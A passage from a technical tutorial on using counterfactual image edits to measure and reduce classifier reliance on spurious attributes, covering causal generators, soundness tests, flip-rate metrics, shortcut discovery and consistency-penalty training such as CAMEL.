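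For images, abduction requires a network. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), an encoder infers $u$ from the image and its attributes, and a second network generates the edited image from the same $u$ and the new attributes. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) uses a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE), which infers hidden factors at several levels of detail.

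A diffusion model can edit an image by running its process backwards to recover the noise that would have produced the image, then forwards again with the new attributes. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, point out that this noise mainly encodes low-level structure and can't by itself preserve high-level content. They therefore add a second code, which an encoder infers from the image and which stays fixed during generation.

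Causal generators are often designed to change more than one attribute. *Causal-Adapter* (2026), which adds causal control to an existing text-to-image model, uses a graph in which age and gender influence beards and baldness, so an edit that makes a man older may also make him bald. This edit is reasonable for showing how he would look at 70, but bad for training a baldness classifier to ignore age, because the correct label has changed. Such training needs an edit that keeps the class fixed, or a graph in which the attribute does not influence the class.

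### Checking an edit

The true edited image almost never exists, so researchers check edits for properties that any correct edit must have. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues derived three such tests from the axioms of causal models in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023). Let $\hat f(x, z, z')$ be the generator's edit of image $x$ from attribute value $z$ to $z'$, and let $d$ be a distance between images.

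- **Effectiveness:** a separate classifier should read the value $z'$ from the edited image.
- **Composition:** a null edit, which sets the attribute to the value it already has, should return the original, so $d\big(x, \hat f(x, z, z)\big)$ should be zero.
- **Reversibility:** undoing an edit should restore the original, so $d\big(x, \hat f(\hat f(x, z, z'), z', z)\big)$ should be zero if the true process is invertible.

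Researchers often also measure whether the edited image still shows the same person or object. A common measure is LPIPS, which uses a pretrained network's internal features to compute a distance between two images. The distance is lower for images that look more alike. Rasal and colleagues compare the edited image with the result of a null edit, so that blur from redrawing the image doesn't count as a change of identity.

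No single score is enough to evaluate a generator of counterfactual edits. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes that a generator that always returned the original image would score perfectly on composition and reversibility.

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between changing the attribute and preserving the rest of the image. The study used one generator in two ways to enlarge the fluid-filled cavities in 273 brain scan images from 91 people. The first method, inversion, runs each scan back to noise and then regenerates it. The second skips inversion and changes the scan directly in a series of steps, each based on the difference between the generator's outputs for the new and old attributes.

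| Enlarging the cavities in brain scans | With inversion | Without inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested change achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| LPIPS distance from original, no edit | 0.0508 | 0.0223 |
| LPIPS distance from original, median edit | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| LPIPS distance from original, after edit and undo | 0.4345 | 0.0470 |
| Unstable outputs | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

Inversion achieved almost twice as much of the requested change, but undoing the edit left the scans further from the originals than a typical edit had. Smaller edits are easier to undo, which may explain part of the gap. Inversion also accumulates small errors in both directions. The inversion-free method leaves its internal version of the image unchanged when the new and old attributes are the same, because the difference between the two outputs is then zero at every step.

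On CelebA, the inversion-free edits for baldness had an LPIPS distance of only 0.049 from the originals, which would be excellent if the edits had worked, but they mostly failed to make people bald. Their F1 score for effectiveness was 0.039 out of a maximum of 1. Vishnubhatla and colleagues therefore count identity scores only where the edit clearly took effect.

Other recent generators do better on some tests. In *Causal-Adapter*, null edits on CelebA had an LPIPS distance of 0.017, compared with 0.122 for an HVAE. After the generator edited eyeglasses in high-resolution faces and reversed the edit, the average pixel error was 0.049, compared with 0.185 for the method of Rasal and colleagues. Both methods were highly effective, with F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97.

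Effectiveness scores from different papers are hard to compare. For age edits on CelebA, *Causal-Adapter* reports an F1 score of 0.65 for the HVAE, while Vishnubhatla and colleagues report 0.25. Effectiveness and identity scores can also miss serious failures. One generator that Vishnubhatla and colleagues trained from scratch produced similar faces for many different people, but this did not show in either score.

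*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter composition test, which checks whether the result of a sequence of edits depends on the order or number of steps. But even a generator that passes every test may be wrong. Suppose an image shows an attribute $z$ and one other detail, each 0 or 1, and the detail is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of $z$. One generator changes $z$ and keeps the detail, while another flips the detail whenever it changes $z$. Both produce the right attribute, return the original after a null edit, and restore it when the edit is undone. Both fit the data perfectly, so choosing between them requires an assumption about how the images came about.

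### When the generator changes correlated attributes

The most serious objection to edited images is that the generator may learn the same correlation as the classifier. If most blond people in its training data are women, changing a woman into a man may also darken the hair. A perfect hair-colour classifier would then change its prediction, which would inflate its flip rate and make it appear to depend on sex. Training it for consistency on such pairs would teach it to ignore hair colour, the feature it should use.

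*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows this kind of error in an earlier method, which put dark patches on some women's chins when it made them look older, because older men in the data more often had beards. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that fast explanation methods can change hair colour and gender together on CelebA. When the plain version of *Causal-Adapter* added beards to women, it also gave them male facial features.

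Developers often train causal generators with auxiliary classifiers, which reward edited images for clearly showing the requested attributes. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) found that this training can also alter attributes that the edit should leave alone. They named the problem attribute amplification and traced it to hard labels, which record each attribute as a definite yes or no. A chest X-ray with slight signs of disease has the same hard label as one with obvious signs, so a generator that has to match this label while changing the patient's sex may also exaggerate the disease. To fix this, they use soft labels, which can express intermediate degrees.

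Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, found a different cause in diffusion models. These models often change an attribute too weakly, so developers use guidance to strengthen the effect. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image $x_t$ twice, once with the list of attributes $c$ and once without it ($\varnothing$), and then exaggerates the difference:

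$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Setting $\omega = 1$ exaggerates nothing. A larger $\omega$ gives more weight to images that show the attributes in $c$ clearly. If one image fits the attributes twice as well as another, $\omega = 2.5$ raises its relative weight from 2 to $2^{2.5}$, or about 5.7. But $c$ lists all the attributes, including those that should stay the same. When the researchers asked for a smile, strong guidance also made people look older and added glasses. On mammograms, changing breast density increased the number of circular skin markers, which are similar to the bandages in ISIC.

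Factored guidance uses separate weights for the attributes that the edit should affect and those it should not:

$$\epsilon_{\text{factored}} = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \omega_{\text{aff}}\big[\epsilon(x_t, c_{\text{aff}}) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big] + \omega_{\text{inv}}\big[\epsilon(x_t, c_{\text{inv}}) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

A developer can then raise $\omega_{\text{aff}}$ and leave $\omega_{\text{inv}}$ low, without retraining the model.

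Xia and colleagues measured amplification as the increase in how well a separate classifier could recognise attributes that the edit should not have changed. They scored this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it. When they edited sex in chest X-rays, the AUC for other attributes rose by 10.7 points with standard guidance, 9.0 with an HVAE, 5.7 with an HVAE trained on soft labels, and 0.6 with factored guidance. The AUC for sex rose by 7.6 points with factored guidance. When they edited the disease instead, the AUC for disease rose by 18.8 points and the AUC for other attributes rose by 0.6.

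These are large improvements, but they don't fully answer the objection. The study measures the effect of guidance relative to the same diffusion model without it, so the score can miss a correlation already present in the unguided edits. The method also assumes that the two groups of attributes are independent given the noisy image. Xia and colleagues advise putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group, where they share one weight. But separate weights are most needed when a spurious correlation is strong, which is also when the independence assumption is least plausible.

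Other remedies try to separate the attributes inside the generator. *Causal-Adapter* gives each attribute its own code and adds a loss that keeps the codes apart. In the published examples, the generator could then add a beard to a woman without making her face look male. A broader measure of unnecessary change improved only slightly, from 0.317 to 0.310. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* looks for separate directions of change, and a person judges each direction once instead of judging every image.

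An accurate causal graph can help too. *Causal-Adapter* includes a test on synthetic pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. Without a graph, moving the light also moved the pendulum, and the average error in its angle was 0.183. With the correct graph, the error was 0.035. With an incorrect graph, the angle error was 0.040, but the error in the shadow's length was twice as large as with the correct graph.

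Developers can also remove the correlation before they train the generator. Monteiro and colleagues do this by resampling the data so that every attribute is independent of the others. For Waterbirds, balancing the backgrounds within the waterbird class would mean using each of the 56 pictures on land about 19 times as often as each picture on water. Resampling adds no new birds, and it is impossible if a combination is missing, as in ISIC.

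The classifiers used to check the edits can have the same problem. If a network that checks for sex has learned to use hair colour, an edit that changed only the hair may pass its check. Monteiro and colleagues warn about such shortcuts and use the same resampling to avoid them. For ISIC, resampling would again require real images of malignant lesions with bandages, so pasting a bandage beside an untouched lesion is easier to trust than a learned edit.

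## Measuring reliance by editing the image

When two subgroups differ in accuracy, the attribute that separates them may not be the cause. In ISIC, for example, the bandaged images seem easier to classify even without their bandages. Comparing an image with an edited copy avoids this problem because both show the same lesion. If the edit is accurate, any change in the output comes from the bandage.

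### Accuracy gaps with other causes

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, studied a skin classifier that missed acne more often in older patients. The classifier could plausibly have been using age as a shortcut, because acne patients in the data were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the network's internal features carried a lot of information about age. The researchers trained many versions of the network with a second output that predicted age, and used the training signal from this output to make the features carry more or less age information. The gap changed little as the age information varied. The correlation between the error in recovering age and the size of the gap was −0.18, which was not statistically significant, so they concluded that the gap had another cause. However, they took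 an only slightly stronger correlation, −0.22, as a sign of shortcut learning in a chest X-ray classifier.

They also found that a network can carry information about an attribute without using it much. Among chest X-ray networks that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6 percent per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47 percent after training on biased data.

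A performance gap between the sexes can also come from a spurious feature other than sex. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes a chest X-ray network that detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) less well in women than in men, even when trained only on women. Anatomy is one possible explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) attributes the gap to chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition. Classifiers use drains to predict pneumothorax, and drains are not equally common in men and women. If that is right, editing the patient's sex in an image but leaving the drain in place would change the classifier's output little, while removing the drain could change its diagnosis.

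### Background swaps

An earlier form of the edit test pasted objects onto new backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) did this with ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. It compared accuracy on two test sets, one with each object on a background typical of its class and one with random backgrounds. The difference, called the BG-gap, ranged from 6.0 to 22.0 points across the networks tested. Both sets consist of pasted images, so any loss of accuracy from the pasting itself should largely cancel out.

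The BG-gap measures only the net change in accuracy, however. If random backgrounds turned 15 percent of predictions from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right, the gap would be 10 points, although at least 20 percent of predictions had changed. Comparing the two predictions for each object would count all these changes.

### Flip rate and prediction variance

Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, define two measures that compare predictions image by image. Let $g(x)$ be the probability of disease that a classifier gives to image $x$, and let $\hat y(x)$ be its decision, which is "ill" if $g(x)$ is above a fixed threshold. Let $x_i(z)$ be image $i$ edited to have attribute value $z$, drawn from a distribution $q$ that the tester chooses, such as half men and half women. The flip rate is

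$$S_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr_{z \sim q}\big[\hat y(x_i(z)) \ne \hat y(x_i)\big]$$

and the prediction variance is

$$S_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{Var}_{z \sim q}\big[g(x_i(z))\big]$$

Suppose that the threshold is 0.5 and that each of two patients has four edited images:

| | Original | Edited versions | Flips | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.55 | 0.45, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55 | 2 of 4 | 0.00145 |
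| Patient B | 0.90 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0 of 4 | 0.01250 |

The flip rate is 25 percent and the prediction variance is about 0.007. All the flips come from patient A, whose prediction barely changes but starts near the threshold. Patient B's prediction changes much more but never crosses the threshold. The flip rate therefore depends partly on how many patients have predictions near the threshold, so it makes sense to report both measures.

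A hospital could compute both measures before confirming any diagnoses, because neither depends on which patients are actually ill. For the same reason, neither measures the classifier's accuracy.

If the diagnoses are available, the edits can also be used to measure loss. Ibrahim and colleagues average a patient's predictions over the edits, which they call counterfactual marginalisation, and compute the loss of that average. Alternatively, they average the losses on the individual edited images, which gives the expected loss over edits. If the classifier assigns probabilities of illness of 0.9 and 0.3 to an ill patient's two edits, the average prediction is 0.6 and its loss is 0.51, but the expected loss is 0.65. The expected loss is higher because averaging the predictions first hides some of their disagreement.

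### Planted biases in chest X-ray classifiers

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether these measures detect bias by introducing it deliberately. Their classifiers were used to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in two large collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. A causal generator made 16 edited versions of each patient's image, one for every combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90.

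To plant the simplest kind of bias, the researchers added 0.5, 1 or 2 to the logit for every female patient. Adding 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73. For a second kind, they trained classifiers after discarding 80, 90 or 95 percent of the ill men and healthy women. If the four subgroups had started out equal in size, discarding 95 percent would leave a training set in which 95 percent of images showed ill women or healthy men. Backgrounds match the type of bird at the same rate in Waterbirds. A third kind linked illness to older age in a similar way.

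The table shows the unmodified classifier and some of the biased ones. The two loss columns are for training and testing on CheXpert, and the last column is for classifiers trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR.

| Planted bias | Ordinary loss | Expected loss over edits | Flip rate, cross-dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 0.594 | 14.3 |
| Offset of 1 for women | 0.443 | 0.771 | 18.8 |
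| Offset of 2 for women | 0.502 | 0.919 | 24.3 |
| Strongest sex bias in training | 0.443 | 0.699 | 15.8 |
| Strongest age bias in training | 0.512 | 0.758 | 17.4 |

An offset of 1 barely changed the ordinary loss but raised the expected loss over edits by 0.177. Measuring AUC separately for men and women would not have revealed the offset either, because the offset does not change how patients are ranked within each sex. The ordinary loss may have stayed flat because the original probabilities were slightly too low. An offset of 0.5 reduced the average mismatch between predicted and actual disease rates from 0.030 to 0.019.

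When the researchers trained and tested on MIMIC-CXR, an offset of 1 raised the ordinary loss, from 0.335 to 0.359, as well as the expected loss over edits. But the expected loss tracked the planted bias more reliably. In the CheXpert experiment, the researchers increased the bias in nine steps. Averaged over three runs, the expected loss rose in 8.66 of those steps and the ordinary loss in 6.33.

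The source of the extra loss is less clear. The test set has as many women as men, and the disease is equally common in both. A classifier that called every woman ill and every man healthy would be right half of the time on the test set and also on the edited images, since half of them show women. If the edits are accurate and the men and women are otherwise alike, reliance on sex can't by itself make the expected loss higher than the ordinary loss. The difference must come from something else about the edited images. They may have an unusual spread of ages, since every patient appears equally often at 20 and at 90, or the generator may have made mistakes. The flip rate is easier to interpret here, because a classifier that looked only at sex would have a flip rate of 50 percent.

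### Estimates for rare subgroups

Edits can also make estimates for small subgroups less noisy. Suppose a tester wants the average prediction for a subgroup with $n_z$ of the $n$ test patients. The usual estimate averages over those $n_z$ patients alone, so its variance is $\sigma^2/n_z$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of predictions within the subgroup. The alternative is to edit every test image to have the subgroup's attribute value and average over all $n$. Ibrahim and colleagues show that the variance of this estimate is at most

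$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma_{\text{gen}}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{gen}}^2$ is the variance that the generator adds through its own randomness. With 50 subgroup members among 1,000 patients, and a generator that adds as much variance as there was to begin with, the variance falls from $\sigma^2/50$ to at most $\sigma^2/500$. The typical error is then about a third as large. Ibrahim and colleagues compare this with a medical trial in which every patient receives both treatments, which needs fewer patients than one that compares two separate groups.

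The result assumes that the generator's causal model is correct. If the generator makes every edited lung look slightly diseased, averaging over more patients makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The result also assumes that the edited patients are comparable to the real members of the rare subgroup. If the real members come to hospital later and sicker than everyone else, edited images of other patients won't reflect that.

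### How many flips come from the generator

In the cross-dataset test, the unmodified classifier changed its decision on 14.3 percent of edited images. Planting the strongest sex bias raised this rate by only 1.5 percentage points, so about nine-tenths of the biased classifier's changed decisions would have occurred without the planted bias. The strongest age bias raised the rate by 3.1 points.

The unmodified classifier learned from ordinary hospital data and may well use age or sex, so some of the 14.3 percent may reflect real reliance. But the generator had trained only on CheXpert and was editing images from a different collection, and even slight blur could change the decision for patients near the threshold. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the realism and causal validity of the generator. The comparison between classifiers is more trustworthy than the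 absolute rates because all the classifiers received the same edited images.

A null edit would help separate the two explanations. The tester asks the generator to give a patient the age and sex the patient already has, then counts how often the classifier changes its decision. If null edits flipped 12 percent of decisions, most of the 14.3 percent would probably come from generator error. If they flipped 1 percent, blur from redrawing could explain very little of it. Ibrahim and colleagues don't report this control.

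*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) edits pictures to test a model that answers questions about them. The researchers had an image editor remove one object from each of 500 pictures, then had the same editor redraw the pictures without changing anything. When the model answered before explaining itself, removing an object changed 9.4 percent of its answers and redrawing alone changed 3.6 percent. When the model explained itself first, the figures were 13.8 and 8.0 percent. The difference between removal and redrawing is 5.8 points in both cases, so the higher removal rate when the model explains first does not by itself show that it is more sensitive to the missing objects.

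Subtracting the two rates is only a rough correction, since the prediction for the same image can change for both reasons. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) compares the classifier's output on each edited face with its output on a redrawn but unedited version of the same face, which cancels most of the effect of redrawing. The correction may be unnecessary with a good enough generator. In *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images, a classifier's logits were nearly the same for an original and its reconstruction, although the generator had trouble with small text.

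The null flip rate is best treated as a check for one kind of generator error, because null edits can't reveal errors that appear only when the attribute changes. The inversion-free method of Vishnubhatla and colleagues passes a null edit almost by design, so its null flip rate would probably be low however inaccurate its other edits were. When Xia and colleagues used standard guidance to try to change only the disease in a chest X-ray, the patient's apparent race and sex also changed, and a null edit might not have revealed this.

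### What the edit leaves unchanged

Human inspection can catch some of the remaining errors. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, edited the apparent sex of people in 720 CelebA photographs and had five annotators judge each pair, which left only 230 pairs. A second panel found that the edit had changed sex correctly in 96.5 percent of these and had preserved hair colour and smiles in 96.0 percent. An ordinary hair-colour classifier had a flip rate of 10.3 percent on the 230 pairs, and bad edits are a less likely explanation for these flips because people had checked the images.

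Even with accurate edits, a low flip rate doesn't guarantee similar accuracy across subgroups. Jung and colleagues also trained a classifier with a consistency penalty, which reduced the flip rate to 2.5 percent, but the largest accuracy difference between men and women with the same hair colour rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points on the ordinary test set.

They suggest that the classifier was using a feature such as hair length, which is correlated with sex but isn't caused by the facial features they edited. Changing a jawline and adding a beard doesn't change hair length, so a classifier that associates long hair with blondness gives the same answer before and after the edit. It still makes more errors on blond men, who usually have short hair. Jung and colleagues prove that, for a classifier that passes the edit test perfectly, the remaining gap can be no larger than the average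 effect of changing this other feature as much as possible. A tester who suspects that the classifier uses hair length would have to edit that as well.

### Finding an attribute nobody has named

All these tests start with an attribute that someone already suspects. One way to find others is to search for clusters of similar images on which a classifier does badly. *Slicing Through Bias* did this with chest X-rays, recovering the known problem with chest drains and suggesting a new one, in which the classifier treats heart monitor cables as a sign of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

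People have to interpret such clusters, and the results depend on how the search measures similarity. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data. Both exposed similar performance gaps, but 4 of the biomedical version's 15 clusters were linked to lung disease, compared with none of ordinary CLIP's. A cluster shows only that errors and a feature occur together.

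Cohen and colleagues use edits to discover which features a classifier relies on. They alter a face until one classifier's output falls, then run classifiers for other attributes on the altered face and see which outputs change. In CelebA, being male and having a big nose are strongly correlated, both in the labels and in the classifiers' predictions. But edits that lowered the "male" classifier's output barely affected the "big nose" classifier's, so the "male" classifier apparently makes little use of nose size. The method can reveal unexpected features, but only among attributes for which a classifier already exists.

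*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, from October 2026, describes a method called DiDAE that needs no such list. It takes the internal representation of a large pretrained network such as CLIP and a ready-made dictionary of directions in it, each of which ideally corresponds to one visual concept. To find the directions that matter to a particular classifier, DiDAE does the following:

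1. Approximate the classifier's score with a weighted sum of as few directions as possible. Only these directions remain candidates.
2. For each image and candidate, move the representation along the direction to the most extreme value found in real images. Continue only if the approximation predicts a flip.
3. Turn the altered representation back into a picture and show it to the real classifier.
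4. Count a verified flip if the decision changes and the new picture has moved along the direction as intended.

DiDAE then ranks the directions by their verified flips, and a person looks at the pictures before and after the edit to decide which directions are spurious.

The researchers applied this to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. The top direction changed the car's body, which is legitimate evidence. The second was railway tracks, with 40 verified flips, and the third was graffiti. An earlier study had reported graffiti as a spurious feature of freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The "tracks" direction actually represented a view straight down receding tracks, and the classifier labeled even an empty track a freight car.

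The pictures are weaker evidence than one might expect from the count of 40. Many of the edits recomposed the whole scene, often leaving no car in it. When the passenger car is gone, a flip from "passenger car" to "freight car" is hard to attribute to the tracks alone. The shortcut also did little visible harm on real photographs with tracks, where the classifier got 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars wrong. Retraining on the edited images raised average accuracy across the four subgroups from 96.4 to 97.2 percent, which is some support for the diagnosis.

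To test the method on a known feature, the researchers trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats on images chosen so that a water jet indicated the class. The method ranked the water jet first, with 92 verified flips. Checking the flips with real pictures made a large difference. A direction automatically labeled "hertfordshire" had the second-most predicted flips, 309, but only 4 were verified. DiDAE can't find a feature that has no direction in the dictionary.

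Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, address a different case, where the auditor can name the attribute but doesn't know which parts of the image reveal it, or whether these are the same in every image. Their method uses attribution maps, which estimate how much each region of an image contributes to a network's decision. It compares the maps of three networks: the one under audit, one trained to predict the attribute, and one trained for the original task on roughly balanced data. If the audited and attribute networks emphasise the same regions, beyond what the balanced network would explain, those regions probably contain a shortcut.

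Earlier work averaged such maps over a whole dataset, but Achara and colleagues sort the images into groups with similar maps. In each of five datasets, including CelebA, Waterbirds and ISIC, they found several groups with different shortcut regions and different error rates, so an auditor can inspect the riskiest images first. The maps show where a cue is but not what it is. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which other attribution methods highlighted the same part of the face for a pointy-nose classifier and a big-nose classifier, although the two classifiers responded to edits in opposite ways.

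## How a consistency penalty works

Developers can use edited pairs to train a classifier as well as to test it. They add the difference between the outputs on a pair to the training loss, so that training reduces it. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for image $x$ before conversion to a probability, and let $x'$ be the edited image. The simplest version of the loss is

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\big(f(x) - f(x')\big)^2$$

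The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the consistency penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

In the earlier maximum-margin example with two-number images, an image of class $+1$ had a core value of 1 and an attribute value of 2, and the maximum-margin weights were $(0.2, 0.4)$. Editing the attribute from 2 to $-2$ lowers the score from 1 to $-0.6$, so the squared difference is 2.56. For any weights, the edit changes the score by $4w_2$, where $w_2$ is the attribute's weight, so the penalty is $16w_2^2$. This penalty shrinks only the attribute's weight, whereas an ordinary penalty on large weights also shrinks the core feature's weight.

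The penalty also detects reliance that memorisation hides. In the example with the odd branch, the weights $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ gave every training image a margin of exactly 1, so the training margins did not reveal the reliance. Editing the minority image's attribute while leaving the branch in place raises its score from 1 to $\tfrac73$ and gives a penalty of about 1.8.

### Variance within a group

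Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, proposed an early version of this idea. They group images that share a class and an identifier, such as photographs of one person wearing glasses, and penalise the variance of the scores within each group:

$$\hat{C} = \frac{V_1 + V_2 + \dots + V_m}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of groups and $V_j$ is the variance in group $j$, the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. In a group of two, each score differs from the mean by half the difference between the scores, so the variance is the squared difference divided by four. An image without a partner contributes zero. Edited images use the number of the original image as their identifier, so the formula works for any number of edits. The prediction variance that Ibrahim and colleagues use for testing is the same quantity computed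 on probabilities.

When each group consists of real photographs of the same person, nobody has to name the spurious attribute. But the penalty can only reduce reliance on features that vary within the groups, so if each person appears in front of a single background, it won't reduce reliance on backgrounds.

The penalty can work with only a few groups. In one simulation with 20,000 training points, of which only 500 were grouped observations, standard training had a 51 percent error rate after the spurious feature shifted, while training with the variance penalty had an error rate close to zero. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) also uses few pairs, often fewer than 3 percent of the training data, and applies them in a separate corrective update.

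Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's first theorem explains why so few groups can suffice in a linear model. An infinitely strong penalty forces the scores within each group to be equal, so the classifier can't give weight to any direction in which the grouped images differ. If there are at least as many grouped observations as spurious dimensions, the differences cover all those dimensions. As the training set grows, the penalised classifier's worst loss over arbitrarily large shifts in the spurious features approaches the best possible value, while ERM's worst loss is infinite. The proof assumes logistic regression and spurious features that affect the pixels linearly, so it doesn't cover deep networks.

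Their second theorem concerns small shifts and a related penalty, the standard deviation of the loss within a group. To a first approximation, the worst expected loss over shifts up to a given size is

$$\text{expected loss} + \sqrt{\xi} \times \text{average within-group standard deviation of the loss}$$

where $\xi$ is the squared size of the shift relative to the variation already present within groups. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{\xi}$ therefore protects against shifts of that size, and a shift twice as large requires twice the penalty. Since developers seldom know the size of a future shift, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest using the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't considerably raise the loss on held-out data.

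### The CAMEL losses

Goel and colleagues built the training method CAMEL (CycleGAN Augmented Model Patching) around their CycleGAN edits. Each training image gets one edited version for every subgroup of its class, including the subgroup it already belongs to. For example, a photo of a gull on water gets a version on land and a redrawn version on water.

CAMEL compares predicted probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same and grows as they differ:

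$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Let $f(x)$ now stand for the predicted class probabilities, $\tilde{x}_z$ for the version of $x$ in subgroup $z$, $k$ for the number of subgroups in the class, and $\tilde{m}$ for the average prediction over the $k$ edited versions. The two parts of the penalty are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x}_z)\,\|\,\tilde{m}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,\tilde{m}\big)$$

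Self-consistency, $\mathcal{L}_s$, compares the edited versions with one another. Both edited versions come from the generator, so an artefact that affects them in the same way doesn't raise $\mathcal{L}_s$. Translation consistency, $\mathcal{L}_t$, compares the original with the average edited version, which discourages the network from treating real and edited images differently. The full penalty, $\mathcal{L}_c$, is the average of the two.

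Suppose that a network gives the gull's edited versions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of being a waterbird, and gives the original 0.95. The average over the edited versions is 0.75, and the calculation is:

- **Self-consistency:** the divergences of 0.9 and 0.6 from 0.75 are 0.072 and 0.054 nats, which average 0.063.
- **Translation consistency:** the divergence of 0.95 from 0.75 is 0.144 nats.
- **Penalty:** the average of 0.063 and 0.144 is 0.104 nats.

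All three predictions favour "waterbird", so the flip rate for this gull is zero, but the penalty still registers the change in confidence.

Comparing probabilities can understate the background's effect when the network is very confident. If the edited versions had probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99, self-consistency would be only 0.002 nats, but their logits would differ by 2.3, compared with 1.8 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. A background effect of that size could still flip the decision on a half-hidden bird. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen avoid this problem by applying their penalty to logits, and a large $\lambda$ may partly compensate for it in CAMEL.

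Earlier consistency methods combined KL divergences differently. Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA) compares the original with each edited version separately, and AugMix includes the original in the average. When Goel and colleagues substituted these losses in CAMEL, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 0.8 points with the UDA loss and 2.5 points with the AugMix loss. These drops are small, so the exact formula probably matters less than the quality of the edits.

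### The full objective and the training loop

CAMEL also changes the classification loss. Group DRO minimises the loss of the single worst subgroup in the whole dataset. CAMEL takes the worst subgroup of each class and averages over the classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAMEL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{z \in Z_y} \mathcal{L}_{y,z}\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c$$

where $Z_y$ is the set of subgroups in class $y$ and $\mathcal{L}_{y,z}$ is the average classification loss on one of them. Suppose that the losses are 0.1 and 0.4 for the two landbird subgroups and 0.3 and 0.9 for the two waterbird subgroups. Group DRO would minimise only the 0.9, while CAMEL minimises the average of 0.4 and 0.9. If one class is simply harder, training still works on the gap within the other.

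The procedure is as follows:

1. For each class, train a generator to translate images between its subgroups.
2. Make an edited version of every training image for each subgroup of its class.
3. Start from a network pretrained on ImageNet.
4. Take a small batch of original images, with their class and subgroup labels, and fetch their edited versions.
5. Compute the network's predictions for all of these images.
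6. Compute the classification loss on the originals, using the worst subgroup of each class.
7. Compute self-consistency and translation consistency, average them, and multiply by $\lambda$.
8. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the sum of the two losses.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 8, and keep the settings that give the best worst-group accuracy on held-out images.

In this objective, edited images affect training only through the penalty. Training and tuning require subgroup labels, but the finished classifier uses neither these labels nor the generator.

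### The constant classifier and the choice of λ

A network that gives every image a probability of 0.5 has zero penalty, because all its predictions are the same. The classification loss rules this network out, so a developer can't train on the penalty alone.

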